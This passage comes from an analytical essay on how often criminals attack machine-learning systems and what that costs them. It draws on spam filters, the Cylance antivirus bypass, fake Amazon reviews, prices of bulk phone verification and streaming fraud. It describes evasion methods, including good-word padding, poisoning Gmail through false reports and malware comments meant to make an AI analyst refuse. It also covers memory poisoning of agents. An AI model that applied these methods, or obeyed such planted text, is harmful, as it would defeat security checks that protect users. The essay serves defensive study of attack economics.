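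| What the attacker does | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public collections of text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests until he has enough good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests to find the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

At Storm's retail price, sending the emails for the most thorough search would cost about $5.50, though checking the results would take more work than sending them. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for a spammer with 10 million emails to deliver, but thought 10,000 might be too many against a filter that guarded 1,000 accounts. In the formula, these tests are part of the development cost F.

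The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use. But it gave a few words very large weights, and an attacker who could run tests found them. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. Both filters wrongly blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail in these experiments, partly because users label messages carelessly. Lowering that rate to 5 per cent, which is closer to what users would tolerate, made the filters easier to attack.

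Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Attacks that used test messages to choose which words to add cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63 and almost 100 per cent. After the filters had learned from 5,000 further messages, in which the spam carried the added words, they treated those words as signs of spam and blocked between 0.15 per cent less and 1.4 per cent more spam than before the attack. How long an attack works then depends on whether the provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

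Spammers found better places to hide innocent text. Bursztein's account of his anti-abuse work at Google, *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of an attachment. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible copy with the addresses of reputable websites, which the filter could read but the recipient could not see.

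### False reports to Gmail

Spammers can also attack the filter's retraining, because it learns partly from users who press "spam" or "not spam". Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate in Gmail. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. If one had worked, it might have let spam through to every Gmail user at once.

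Bursztein gives no measure of the damage, but the defences he recommends suggest that it was containable. A provider can cap how much any one user contributes to training, run the new filter beside the old one on the same mail before switching, and refuse to launch a filter that fails tests on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Gmail's scale also makes attacks harder. In laboratory tests on one free filter, an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make it unusable, but controlling 1 per cent of Gmail's training messages would take an enormous number of accounts.

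Unlike adding words, this attack requires accounts, which cost money. According to Bursztein, limits on how much one account may do have created a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses. A group that buys them in bulk several times in one winter presumably expects a return. Poisoning a filter without accounts seems much less effective. Graham-Cumming once tried to dilute what a filter had learned by sending it spam messages that each consisted of a single nonsense word, and needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 ordinary spam messages delivered.

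### Malware and the Cylance bypass

Antivirus programs face similar attackers, and since the 2010s many have used machine learning to judge whether a file is malicious. In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small firm in Sydney, showed how to fool one of the best known, Cylance PROTECT. Skylight's announcement, quoted in part in the AI Incident Database, calls the bypass "simple and rather amusing". Cylance's makers had tried to keep it from blocking legitimate programs, which left it strongly biased towards files resembling a particular computer game. The researchers added text of the kind found in the game to the end of a malicious file, without changing the malicious part, and Cylance usually passed it.

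According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, development and write-up took about a week. Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50 per cent, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and the company released a fix three days after publication. CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. It also expected the model's remaining features to leave room for similar tricks.

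The choice of Cylance fits Felson and Clarke's account of how offenders choose targets. Skylight's chief executive told SearchSecurity that Cylance was well known, relied almost entirely on AI and was easy to download. Skylight's two researchers had also tried to get a rival product, CrowdStrike's, but found it harder to obtain. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, makes the same point about antivirus companies in general, which sell to home users, so anyone can study a copy in private. The paper describes the bypass as a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters, and lists it among attacks that researchers disclosed and that criminals may never have used.

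Criminals had less reason to use the attack on Cylance's model than its success rate suggests, because they already had packers. A packer compresses or scrambles a program and adds a small piece of code that restores it when it runs, so little of the original program is visible to a scanner that inspects the file. Antivirus programs cannot simply block all packed files, because publishers of legitimate software also use packers to save space or deter copying. Raff and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments with packed malware, argue that these off-the-shelf tools evade modern antivirus products more easily than any attack on the model would. That may be too strong for products that also monitor running programs, but it holds for checking files before they run, which is what Cylance's model did.

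Bursztein reported in 2018 that some services tested malicious files against all the main antivirus programs, while others sold automated packing with a warranty. A criminal who mails a malicious attachment to a million strangers doesn't know which antivirus each of them has. The Cylance trick would have helped him only with Cylance's customers, and for at most a few weeks. A packed file that has passed the testing service should get past most products, and he pays only a small fee while somebody else bears F. A purpose-built attack on one model makes sense mainly for an intruder who knows which antivirus his victim uses and has failed with cheaper methods.

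### Text written for AI analysts

Security companies now also use language models to read suspicious code and explain what it does, and malware authors have started to add text meant to disrupt those models. *GuardBreaker* (September 2026), a report by the security company ESET named after the technique it describes, covers a malicious script containing a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. The request was in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, so it could affect only something that read the file. A language model reading it might refuse to continue, and the malicious code might then escape inspection. The technique exploits the model's safety training, so models that refuse more readily are more vulnerable to it.

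BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and to a program the group uses to download more malware. It adds that public reporting names no AI model or security product the technique has beaten, so it is unclear whether the attempt ever worked.

In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported a case similar to GuardBreaker in *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts*: data-stealing malware for Apple computers with hidden text meant to trick AI-assisted analysis into showing errors. By October there were enough such cases that *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey for Cisco's security research group Talos, treated "AI-analysis evasion" as a category of its own. A scam web page has also been found with a similar trick aimed at an AI system that reviews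 advertisements.

The number of such cases is weak evidence that the technique works. Steady attempts at an attack usually suggest that it is worthwhile, but adding a comment to malware that is going out anyway takes almost no effort, so attackers may keep doing it even if it is useless. Graham-Cumming quotes a filter company complaining of something similar in spam, where random words had little or no effect but kept appearing.

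The defence also takes little effort. BugsToday advises treating a refusal as a reason to inspect the file more closely, never as a clean verdict. Under that rule, the comment probably makes the malware easier to detect, since very few legitimate scripts contain a request for a nuclear weapon. A conventional scanner can search for the phrase, much as retrained spam filters came to treat the spammers' good words as a sign of spam.

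### Other filters that judge a criminal's own material

Many newer models also judge content that criminals can write and rewrite, such as advertisements, apps or marketplace listings. If they follow the pattern of spam filters, attackers will target them as soon as evading them is profitable, whatever technology the models use.

The number of attempts a filter faces should depend mostly on what an attempt costs. At retail prices, the pharmacy spammer needed one sale per 610,000 emails to cover the cost of sending them. Suppose a scam advertisement earns $1,000 if it runs, and each try uses up a $5 advertiser's account. The scammer then needs more than one success in 200 to profit, so a filter that lets through one in 1,000 is good enough to make him stop, although it would be a poor email filter. Operators can set the cost of an attempt, as email providers never could, but only up to the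 price of a stolen account on the black market that Bursztein describes.

Defenders can also control what the attacker learns. Bursztein recommends giving as little feedback as possible and delaying it. Platforms will find this awkward, because honest advertisers deserve a reason when a platform rejects their ads, and scammers get the same reason.

Constant attack also changes which defences are worth using. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a "robust" one, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth using as long as it loses less accuracy than A·p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of its inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the limit is just under one percentage point. If 20 per cent are attacks, it is 19 points.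 The formula leaves out training costs and assumes that every attack beats the ordinary model and none beats the robust one, so 19 is an overestimate. Still, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models because most companies' models are seldom attacked, and that reasoning does not apply to a filter that criminals attack all day.

Spam is a less useful guide to attacks on systems that a criminal can try to fool only a few times. A mortgage fraudster, like a spammer, creates the material the system judges, but he cannot send ten million applications to see which gets through. Each one needs a plausible applicant and a property, and a lender who spots the forgery has a name and address to give the police.

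## Why many vulnerable AI systems are left alone

Many AI systems that would be easy to fool are left alone because attackers have another way to get the same result. Malware authors, for example, could ignore the weakness in Cylance's model because packers already got their files past it. Attackers rarely care about the model itself. They want a payment, a prescription or an escape, and they take whichever route requires the least money, effort and risk.

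A thief who wants a company to pay a false $10,000 invoice could try to fool the AI model that checks invoices, or he could email a clerk a false change of bank details. If fooling the model takes three weeks of skilled work and succeeds half the time, he earns $5,000 on average. If each email takes half a day and succeeds one time in twenty, he can target thirty companies in the same three weeks and earn $15,000 on average. The emails would earn him more even if the attack on the model were certain to succeed. The email-security company Proofpoint remarked in 2026 that targeting people still works, and until that changes, attackers will leave many weak models alone.

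### Scans, hats and road signs

Three of the best-known demonstrations of fooling a model have substitutes that are much easier.

Researchers have altered medical images in ways a doctor would not notice but that make a diagnostic model report cancer in a healthy patient or miss it in a sick one. A dishonest clinic owner is the person most likely to profit, by billing an insurer for unnecessary treatment. An intruder might also want to harm a particular patient. But Raff and colleagues point out that changing the medical record has the same result and takes far less effort than reaching the image and changing it undetected. The clinic owner does not need to break in, because his own staff write the records. False records would no longer help him if insurers ran their own models on the original scans instead of trusting written diagnoses. Criminals who attack hospitals currently mostly use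 ransomware, which makes money without changing anyone's diagnosis.

For someone avoiding a face-recognition camera, such as a shoplifter banned from a chain of stores, a scarf and sunglasses cost less than a hat with a printed paper patch that confuses the model. Unlike the patch, they also work against every model and hide the face from guards and witnesses. The patch's designers found that it worked much less well on models other than the one they built it for, and a shoplifter seldom knows which model a shop uses. Raff and colleagues add that an obvious sticker or a garish "adversarial" jumper makes it clear to everybody nearby that the wearer is hiding something. The patch would have an advantage only where people must leave their faces uncovered, as at a border gate, but an officer there can ask a traveller to take off his hat.

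Few people, if any, would gain from sticking tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can steal the sign, which endangers human drivers as well as self-driving cars of every make. The tape has to fool one manufacturer's model at different distances and in different light, and the car may still stop if it also uses a map. An insurance fraudster can stage a collision with a friend instead. Someone who has bet against a carmaker's shares has a stronger motive to use tape, because they need the car to be at fault, but they could film the failure on a private road and publish it without hurting anyone.

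The simpler methods all work on people too, but the altered scan, the patch and the tape work only where a machine decides alone. A company that removes the last human check from a process may therefore make its model worth attacking for the first time.

### What attackers do to models in use

Academic attacks often rely on gradients, which show how much each small change to an input would move the model's answer. An attacker can use them to find the smallest change that flips the answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for cases of criminals using gradients and found none.

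They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave inconclusive results for some 9,000 web pages, which were left to human analysts. The researchers went through these pages by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They closely examined a small number of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. The sample omits pages that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, which is where a perfect attack would end up.

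Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts (queries) as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A real phisher would probably prefer the faster method, because his time matters more to him than a few hundred extra queries.

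Researchers seldom count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale mark in common, not computing an adversarial example. In the terms used earlier, papers usually report s, the success rate, and leave out F, the development cost.

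Their figures for s may be too high as well. Earlier papers reported black-box attacks that fooled image classifiers more than 95 per cent of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks did worse against commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

An attacker also has to get past the other defenses around the model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The upper layers block bulk attacks, often without machine learning, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict combines results from several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell what blocked a message.

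### What practitioners had met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3 per cent, said yes, but only five described an attack on a model. Three of the five were cases of evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a system to improve their search results. The other two were errors by self-driving cars, and the people who reported them doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose.

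The remaining two cases were poisoning. One respondent gave almost no detail. The other said that employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

At most three of the 139 described a deliberate attack on a model. Nine more gave answers too vague to classify, and if all nine meant such attacks, the share would rise from about 2 to 9 per cent. The other ten described data breaches and ordinary computer crime. Two had computing resources stolen, in one case by criminals mining cryptocurrency, who presumably had no interest in the models.

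Survey participants who called an attack irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach the data or that the attack did not fit their use of AI. Several also doubted that an attacker would bother. The survey is small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. As many as 35 participants may have been academics without industry experience, which could make attacks look rarer than they were.

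In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) then measured how often outsiders do have access by surveying 271 practitioners between April and July 2023.

| What third parties could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Send inputs to the model and see its outputs | 32.8% |
| Reach none of the data, inputs, model or outputs | 25.1% |
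| Obtain the model itself | 7.7% |
| Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Send unlimited queries | 15.5% |
| Send 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% |

In one comparison of published attacks, most of those that assumed limited knowledge needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Hardly any company allowed a number in that range, and most allowed none, a handful or an unlimited number. Thirteen of sixteen papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but such access was also rare in practice.

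Grosse and colleagues suggest that few incidents come to light partly because few settings are vulnerable. That is plausible for poisoning and for attacks that need a copy of the model, but less convincing for evasion. About a third of the systems accepted outsiders' inputs and returned answers, and a quarter of respondents left at least one of the access questions blank. If access were the main obstacle, attacks on those open systems should have been common. Attackers more likely left them alone because most of them controlled nothing an outsider could sell or spend.

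Both surveys date from before companies gave AI agents access to email, files and payments, so they are best treated as a baseline. Newer surveys give much higher figures, but they differ widely in what they count:

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Gartner | 32% met prompt-based attacks on AI applications in the past year |
| Lakera | 15% had a generative-AI security incident in the past year |
| Kroll | 76% had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years |

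The Gartner figure comes from ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate*. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) counts biased outputs as incidents, though these need no attacker. Kroll, a consultancy, uses a phrase broad enough to cover an employee who pastes a confidential file into a chatbot. Both Lakera and Kroll sell security services. Attempts have probably become more common since 2022, because a chatbot accepts text from anybody and trying to mislead one takes no skill. None of these three percentages measures how many attackers gained anything.

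*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, reported that attackers increasingly target AI agents but that documented incidents remain relatively few. It also reported that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model. It cites Apruzzese's and Grosse's groups for that preference, so the claim is not new evidence about agents.

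### Which attacks on models are realistic

Raff and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker does and how much the attacker knows. They call an attack realistic if the attacker has a reasonable chance of success, solvable if defenders have good remedies other than a more robust model, unrealistic if it is likely only when the defender is negligent, and impractical if the knowledge it requires would be too difficult or expensive to get.

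| Attack | Attacker sees only the answers | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

An attacker with full knowledge of an AI system has usually already broken into the company, and so has easier ways to profit. Having only partial knowledge is a serious handicap. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks that always worked with full knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. However, they filled in their grid of attacks, including the likelihood of each, from their own judgement, so it isn't independent evidence that attacks are rare.

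They also reviewed eight supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation.

| Case | What happened | Its weakness as evidence of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers disguised malware with harmless text | No confirmed criminal use |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to find messages that beat the original | Other parts of the product still worked |
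| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | An ordinary security lapse, which outsiders disclosed |
| Translation service | Academics trained a copy on its answers | They copied one language pair, and such products offer over 100 languages |
| Patch on a hat | Academics defeated face recognition | Laboratory data, and easier alternatives |
| Voice identification | Academics played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Seemed to need a known room and a set distance from the microphone |
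| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass face checks, and took $77 million with false invoices | None; this was a real crime |
| Google and Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results in 2011 | Microsoft denied it, and Google suffered little |

Academics carried out three of the attacks, and outsiders disclosed another three before anyone was known to have exploited them. Criminals clearly made money only in the tax case, and Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the loss.

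The choice of cases weakens the review, though. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. Their review therefore shows that automated, algorithmic attacks are rare, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks on AI in general, because criminals favour simple tricks and the review excluded many of them.

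They recommend robust models mainly for companies that have already had data stolen or whose customers receive a copy of the model. They also think governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models have more reason to worry than most. For other companies they prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or retraining every few months so that an attack stops working before it pays for itself.

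### How much accuracy to give up

The previous section's rule, that a robust model should lose less than A·p in accuracy, treats all errors as equally costly, which Raff and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A bank that lends to the wrong customer by honest mistake may still get its money back, if necessary through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country whose courts won't help. The two errors can differ in cost by orders of magnitude.

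Their starting equation allows for this. A is again the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let cn be the cost of an ordinary error, ca the cost of an error on an attack, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. The two models cost the same per input when:

(1 − p)·cn·(1 − A) + p·ca = (1 − p)·cn·(1 − A + z) + p·ca·(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors on honest inputs and fails on every attack. The right side is the robust model, which makes slightly more errors on honest inputs but does no worse on attacks. Cancelling the common terms leaves p·ca·A = z·[(1 − p)·cn + p·ca], so the most accuracy worth giving up is:

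z = p·A·ca / [(1 − p)·cn + p·ca]

For an ordinary model that is 95 per cent accurate, this gives the following limits, in percentage points:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack errors cost 10 times more | Attack errors cost 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

When attacks are rare, the amount of accuracy worth giving up for protection depends only on the frequency of attacks multiplied by their relative cost. A lender that meets one fraudster in 10,000 applicants, and loses 100 times as much to him as to an honest defaulter, should give up about as much accuracy as a company that is attacked 100 times as often but loses the same amount to an attack as to an ordinary error. An operator therefore can't dismiss the risk just because attacks are rare, without knowing what one would cost.

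Robust models also cost more to train. Raff and colleagues say that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1,000 to train and a robust one $100,000, and each makes ten million predictions before being replaced. The extra $99,000 comes to about 1 cent per prediction. If 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model loses half a point of accuracy, and an error costs the same whether or not an attack caused it, the robust model saves an average of 0.45 per cent of the cost of an error on each prediction. It therefore pays for itself only if an error costs more than $2.20. For a lender that judges just 10,000 applications, an error would have to cost more than $2,200, which a bad mortgage easily does.

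The limits in the table are also upper limits, because the contest and the cloud tests suggest that many attacks would fail even against an ordinary model.

### Model theft and poisoning since then

In 2023, Raff and colleagues first questioned whether anyone would want to steal a model. They argued that a thief could build his own and that a stolen copy would always lag behind the original. They gave the example of GPT, a language model that OpenAI licensed exclusively to Microsoft for $1 billion. A year later, volunteers had reproduced much of it and released their version for free. American developers have since accused competitors of distilling their chatbots on a large scale.

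Their test still looks right that theft must be clearly cheaper than building the same product honestly. But they underestimated how expensive honest development would become. The leading models now cost far more to develop, and a company can do well by selling a slightly worse chatbot at a much lower price. The translation example also misled them. Copying a translation service one language pair at a time would mean repeating the attack about 5,000 times, but one general chatbot handles all the languages.

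Raff and colleagues were wrong about poisoning even in the past, at least for systems that learn from strangers, as spammers' false reports to Gmail show. Their argument is stronger for a typical company, which collects its own data and gives outsiders no access to it. They propose that such companies digitally sign every training example and its label, so that any later change is obvious. The saboteurs in Grosse's survey already worked as data labelers, though Raff and colleagues treat an attacker getting hired for that job as a remote possibility.

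AI agents are also open to a kind of poisoning that the grid does not cover. An agent may save notes from one task and rely on them in the next, so an attacker who gets a false note into its memory can influence it without changing its training data. Pustozerova and colleagues list memory poisoning among the methods now in use against agents, but they give no figures for how often it works.

### Attacks that nobody notices

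This evidence may miss successful attacks, because the operator may see only a normal input and a normal answer. Even an operator who discovers an attack has reasons not to report it. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it includes only reported harms. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and spread so evenly around it that the researchers could not use them, which suggests that most respondents were guessing.

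Apruzzese and colleagues accept the objection. They say attackers may well compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet, and they call for better forensic methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence to their search from three years earlier.

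There are two good reasons to doubt that many attacks go unnoticed. First, theft usually leaves a trace even when the method does not. If a bank's fraud model misses a stolen card, the bank soon hears from the card's owner. Second, profitable tricks tend to spread. Criminals openly sell malware-packing services and lists of stolen accounts, and they would probably also sell a reliable way to fool a common model. Neither reason rules out a spy agency that uses a method rarely and tells nobody.

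Operators can also measure how often their own systems are attacked. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts recheck a random sample of a model's decisions. If the experts check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the operator can be about 95 per cent sure that attacks make up less than 0.1 per cent of inputs. Even if each successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the operator should give up at most about one percentage point of accuracy to stop them, according to the table above.

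The check works only if an expert can recognise an attack by looking at the case. A bank's investigator can establish whether an invoice was false, but nobody can say for certain how high a restaurant should rank in a list of recommendations. An owner who pushes his restaurant up a few positions may therefore never be caught in an audit or included in any count of attacks.

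## Open access and false identities: recommenders, reviews and rankings

A recommender, a system that chooses or ranks what users see, learns mostly from what people buy, play, click and rate. It works better with more users, so operators make joining quick and usually free. As a result, one person who can pass for many has the influence of many. A restaurant owner who wants a higher place in the list, for example, could pose as forty satisfied customers. This is poisoning, like the false reports that spammers sent to Gmail, but the owner needs no technical skill and can profit from a very small rise in the ranking.

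Web search had the same problem early on. Search engines count a link from one website to another as a kind of recommendation, so people who sold rankings used fake websites the way others used fake customers, building networks of sites that existed only to link to their clients.

Buying votes pays when

g > n·a

where g is what a higher place in the ranking is worth, n the number of accounts needed to get there and a the price of an account. Suppose one more place on a booking site earns a guesthouse owner $300 a year, and forty good reviews would get him there. At 12 cents an account the votes cost $4.80, and he should buy them. At $20 an account they cost $800, and he shouldn't. The site can't make false accounts impossible, but in this case it only has to push their price above $7.50. The risk of being traced also belongs on the right-hand side, as q·D, the expected cost of punishment.

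The number of accounts depends on how many honest votes the fakes have to outweigh. To raise an average rating from r to t with five-star reviews, when R reviews already exist, a seller needs

n = R·(t − r)/(5 − t)

Raising a product's average rating from 4.2 to 4.4 stars takes one fake five-star review for every three existing reviews. That is 15 fakes for a product with 45 reviews and 1,000 for a product with 3,000. Established products are therefore much more expensive to promote this way, and they usually need it less.

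In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl warned that producers might lie to recommenders to get their goods recommended more often. (A shill is an accomplice who poses as a customer.) Using a large set of film ratings, they examined how the effect depended on the recommender's algorithm, the kind of item and how easily the operator could detect the attack. They also distinguished systems that predict a user's rating from systems that pick a short list. The distinction matters commercially because a tenth of a star means little in a predicted rating but can decide whether a film makes a list of ten. Such an experiment can estimate n, but not what anyone would pay for the result. The best evidence for that comes from Amazon.

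### Bought reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. A reviewer bought the product, left a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day, though many sellers and reviewers appeared in several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them.

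Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants in these groups identified about 1,500 products whose sellers had advertised for fake reviews. The researchers then followed each product's reviews, sales rank and place in Amazon's search results. Most earlier studies lacked this direct evidence and had to infer which reviews were fake from suspicious patterns.

The seller gets most of the price back, because he is refunding a purchase from himself. He loses the product, Amazon's commission, the sales tax and the PayPal fee. For a $25 product in a category where Amazon takes 8 per cent, the sums are:

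| | Product that costs $15 to make | Product that costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.40 | $24.40 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8 | $3 |
| Genuine sales needed to cover the review | 2.4 | 8.1 |

If two products sell at the same price, the one that is cheaper to make needs fewer extra sales to justify a fake review. He et al. think many cheap imports have markups so large that about one sale is enough. Buying fake reviews therefore suits shoddy goods best. It is poorly suited to sabotage, because a seller who wants a fake one-star review of a rival's $25 product must pay about $27.40 with tax and fees, and any customers the rival loses may go to other sellers.

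Few of the buyers were desperate. Their products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have raised some of those ratings. Only 17 of the 1,500 products were in their first week on sale when the buyers sought reviews. But the products averaged only 183 reviews, against 451 for their competitors, and almost none were from well-known brands.

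Once a campaign began, the number of reviews per week nearly doubled from an average of about six, and the average rating rose by about a tenth of a star. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. The product's position in search results improved by about a third and was still better two months after the campaign ended. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but the paid reviewers were also buying the product, and given the number of extra reviews, their purchases could account for all of the increase.

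He and colleagues got round this problem because Amazon happened to delete far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had just begun campaigns or were about to, and the products' review counts barely rose, though the reviewers the sellers recruited presumably still bought them. Comparing these products with similar ones whose campaigns began at other times should therefore separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of the purchases.

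Products that kept their reviews ended up with a sales rank about 31 per cent lower, and so better, than those that lost them, since the bestseller is ranked number one. He and colleagues report the same gap as 45.5 per cent, which is how much higher the rank number was for products that lost reviews. Only 74 products were in that group, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 14 and 45 per cent. The purge also coincided with the start of the pandemic, when demand jumped for some goods and collapsed for others. The researchers allowed for weekly changes that affected all products, and they found no such gap when they repeated the test with false purge dates four weeks earlier and later. The evidence that the reviews themselves increased sales is good, though no one examined sellers' accounts.

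The Amazon data suggest that fake reviews do harm. The share of one-star reviews rose considerably after the campaigns ended, and it passed 20 per cent within two months among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the campaigns began. Some of those customers may have given one star to correct an inflated average, but that too suggests they felt cheated. These findings count against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews might be harmless because the makers of good products gain most from being noticed and so will buy the most reviews, much as they might buy the most advertising.

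### What a false identity costs

Phone numbers are the usual proof that a new user is a person, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell that proof in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced in December 2025, follows the price of passing one text-message check on more than 500 platforms. The average prices for the year to July 2025 were:

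| Country of registration | Price | Platform (worldwide) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify, Grindr | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Passing for an unknown person costs about sixty times as much in Japan as in Russia. The figures can't separate the two causes, so they don't show how much an identification rule alone would raise prices in a country with cheap SIM cards.

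Such a rule protects users much less than the price suggests, because an attacker can register accounts wherever they are cheapest. A Facebook account registered in Russia can comment on an American election, and most readers will not notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts, however, display a phone number that reveals the country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a local account rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. This suggests that national rules raise an attacker's costs mainly where users can see which country an account comes from. X now shows the country, but many of the vendors also sell ways to disguise it.

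Platforms can also raise the price. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, although the SIM cards and American laws are the same for both. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, thought stricter vetting might explain the gap. Stronger demand for WhatsApp accounts could also contribute.

These are asking prices for one step in opening an account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At the lower rate, a 26-cent number costs about $1.25 per successful verification, unless the vendor refunds failures. The account may also not last long. Even so, the prices are tiny compared with the value of most things people use accounts to get. The index's vendors also sell verifications for OpenAI, which would interest anyone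 who wanted to copy a model by querying it through many accounts.

Verifying an Amazon account costs 12 cents, but sellers paid the equivalent of about $19 for a single review. They wanted reviewers in the United States who had written reviews before and would buy the product and write about it in natural English, because Amazon's filters were more likely to catch bots and poorly paid foreign workers. In the condition above, a is the price of an identity that the ranking system will count, which can be more than a hundred times the price of one that can only log in.

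### A thousand listeners who were one man

Music streaming shows that even a paid account can be too cheap to deter fraud. Services such as Spotify put a share of their revenue into a pool each month and divide it according to how many times people play each song. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, posed as both the artists and the listeners to collect royalties. A place in the charts was of little use to him, but he had to get past the systems that look for fraud.

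According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), Smith bought email accounts in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts in invented names. In an October 2017 email to himself, he calculated that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440. At half a cent per play, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

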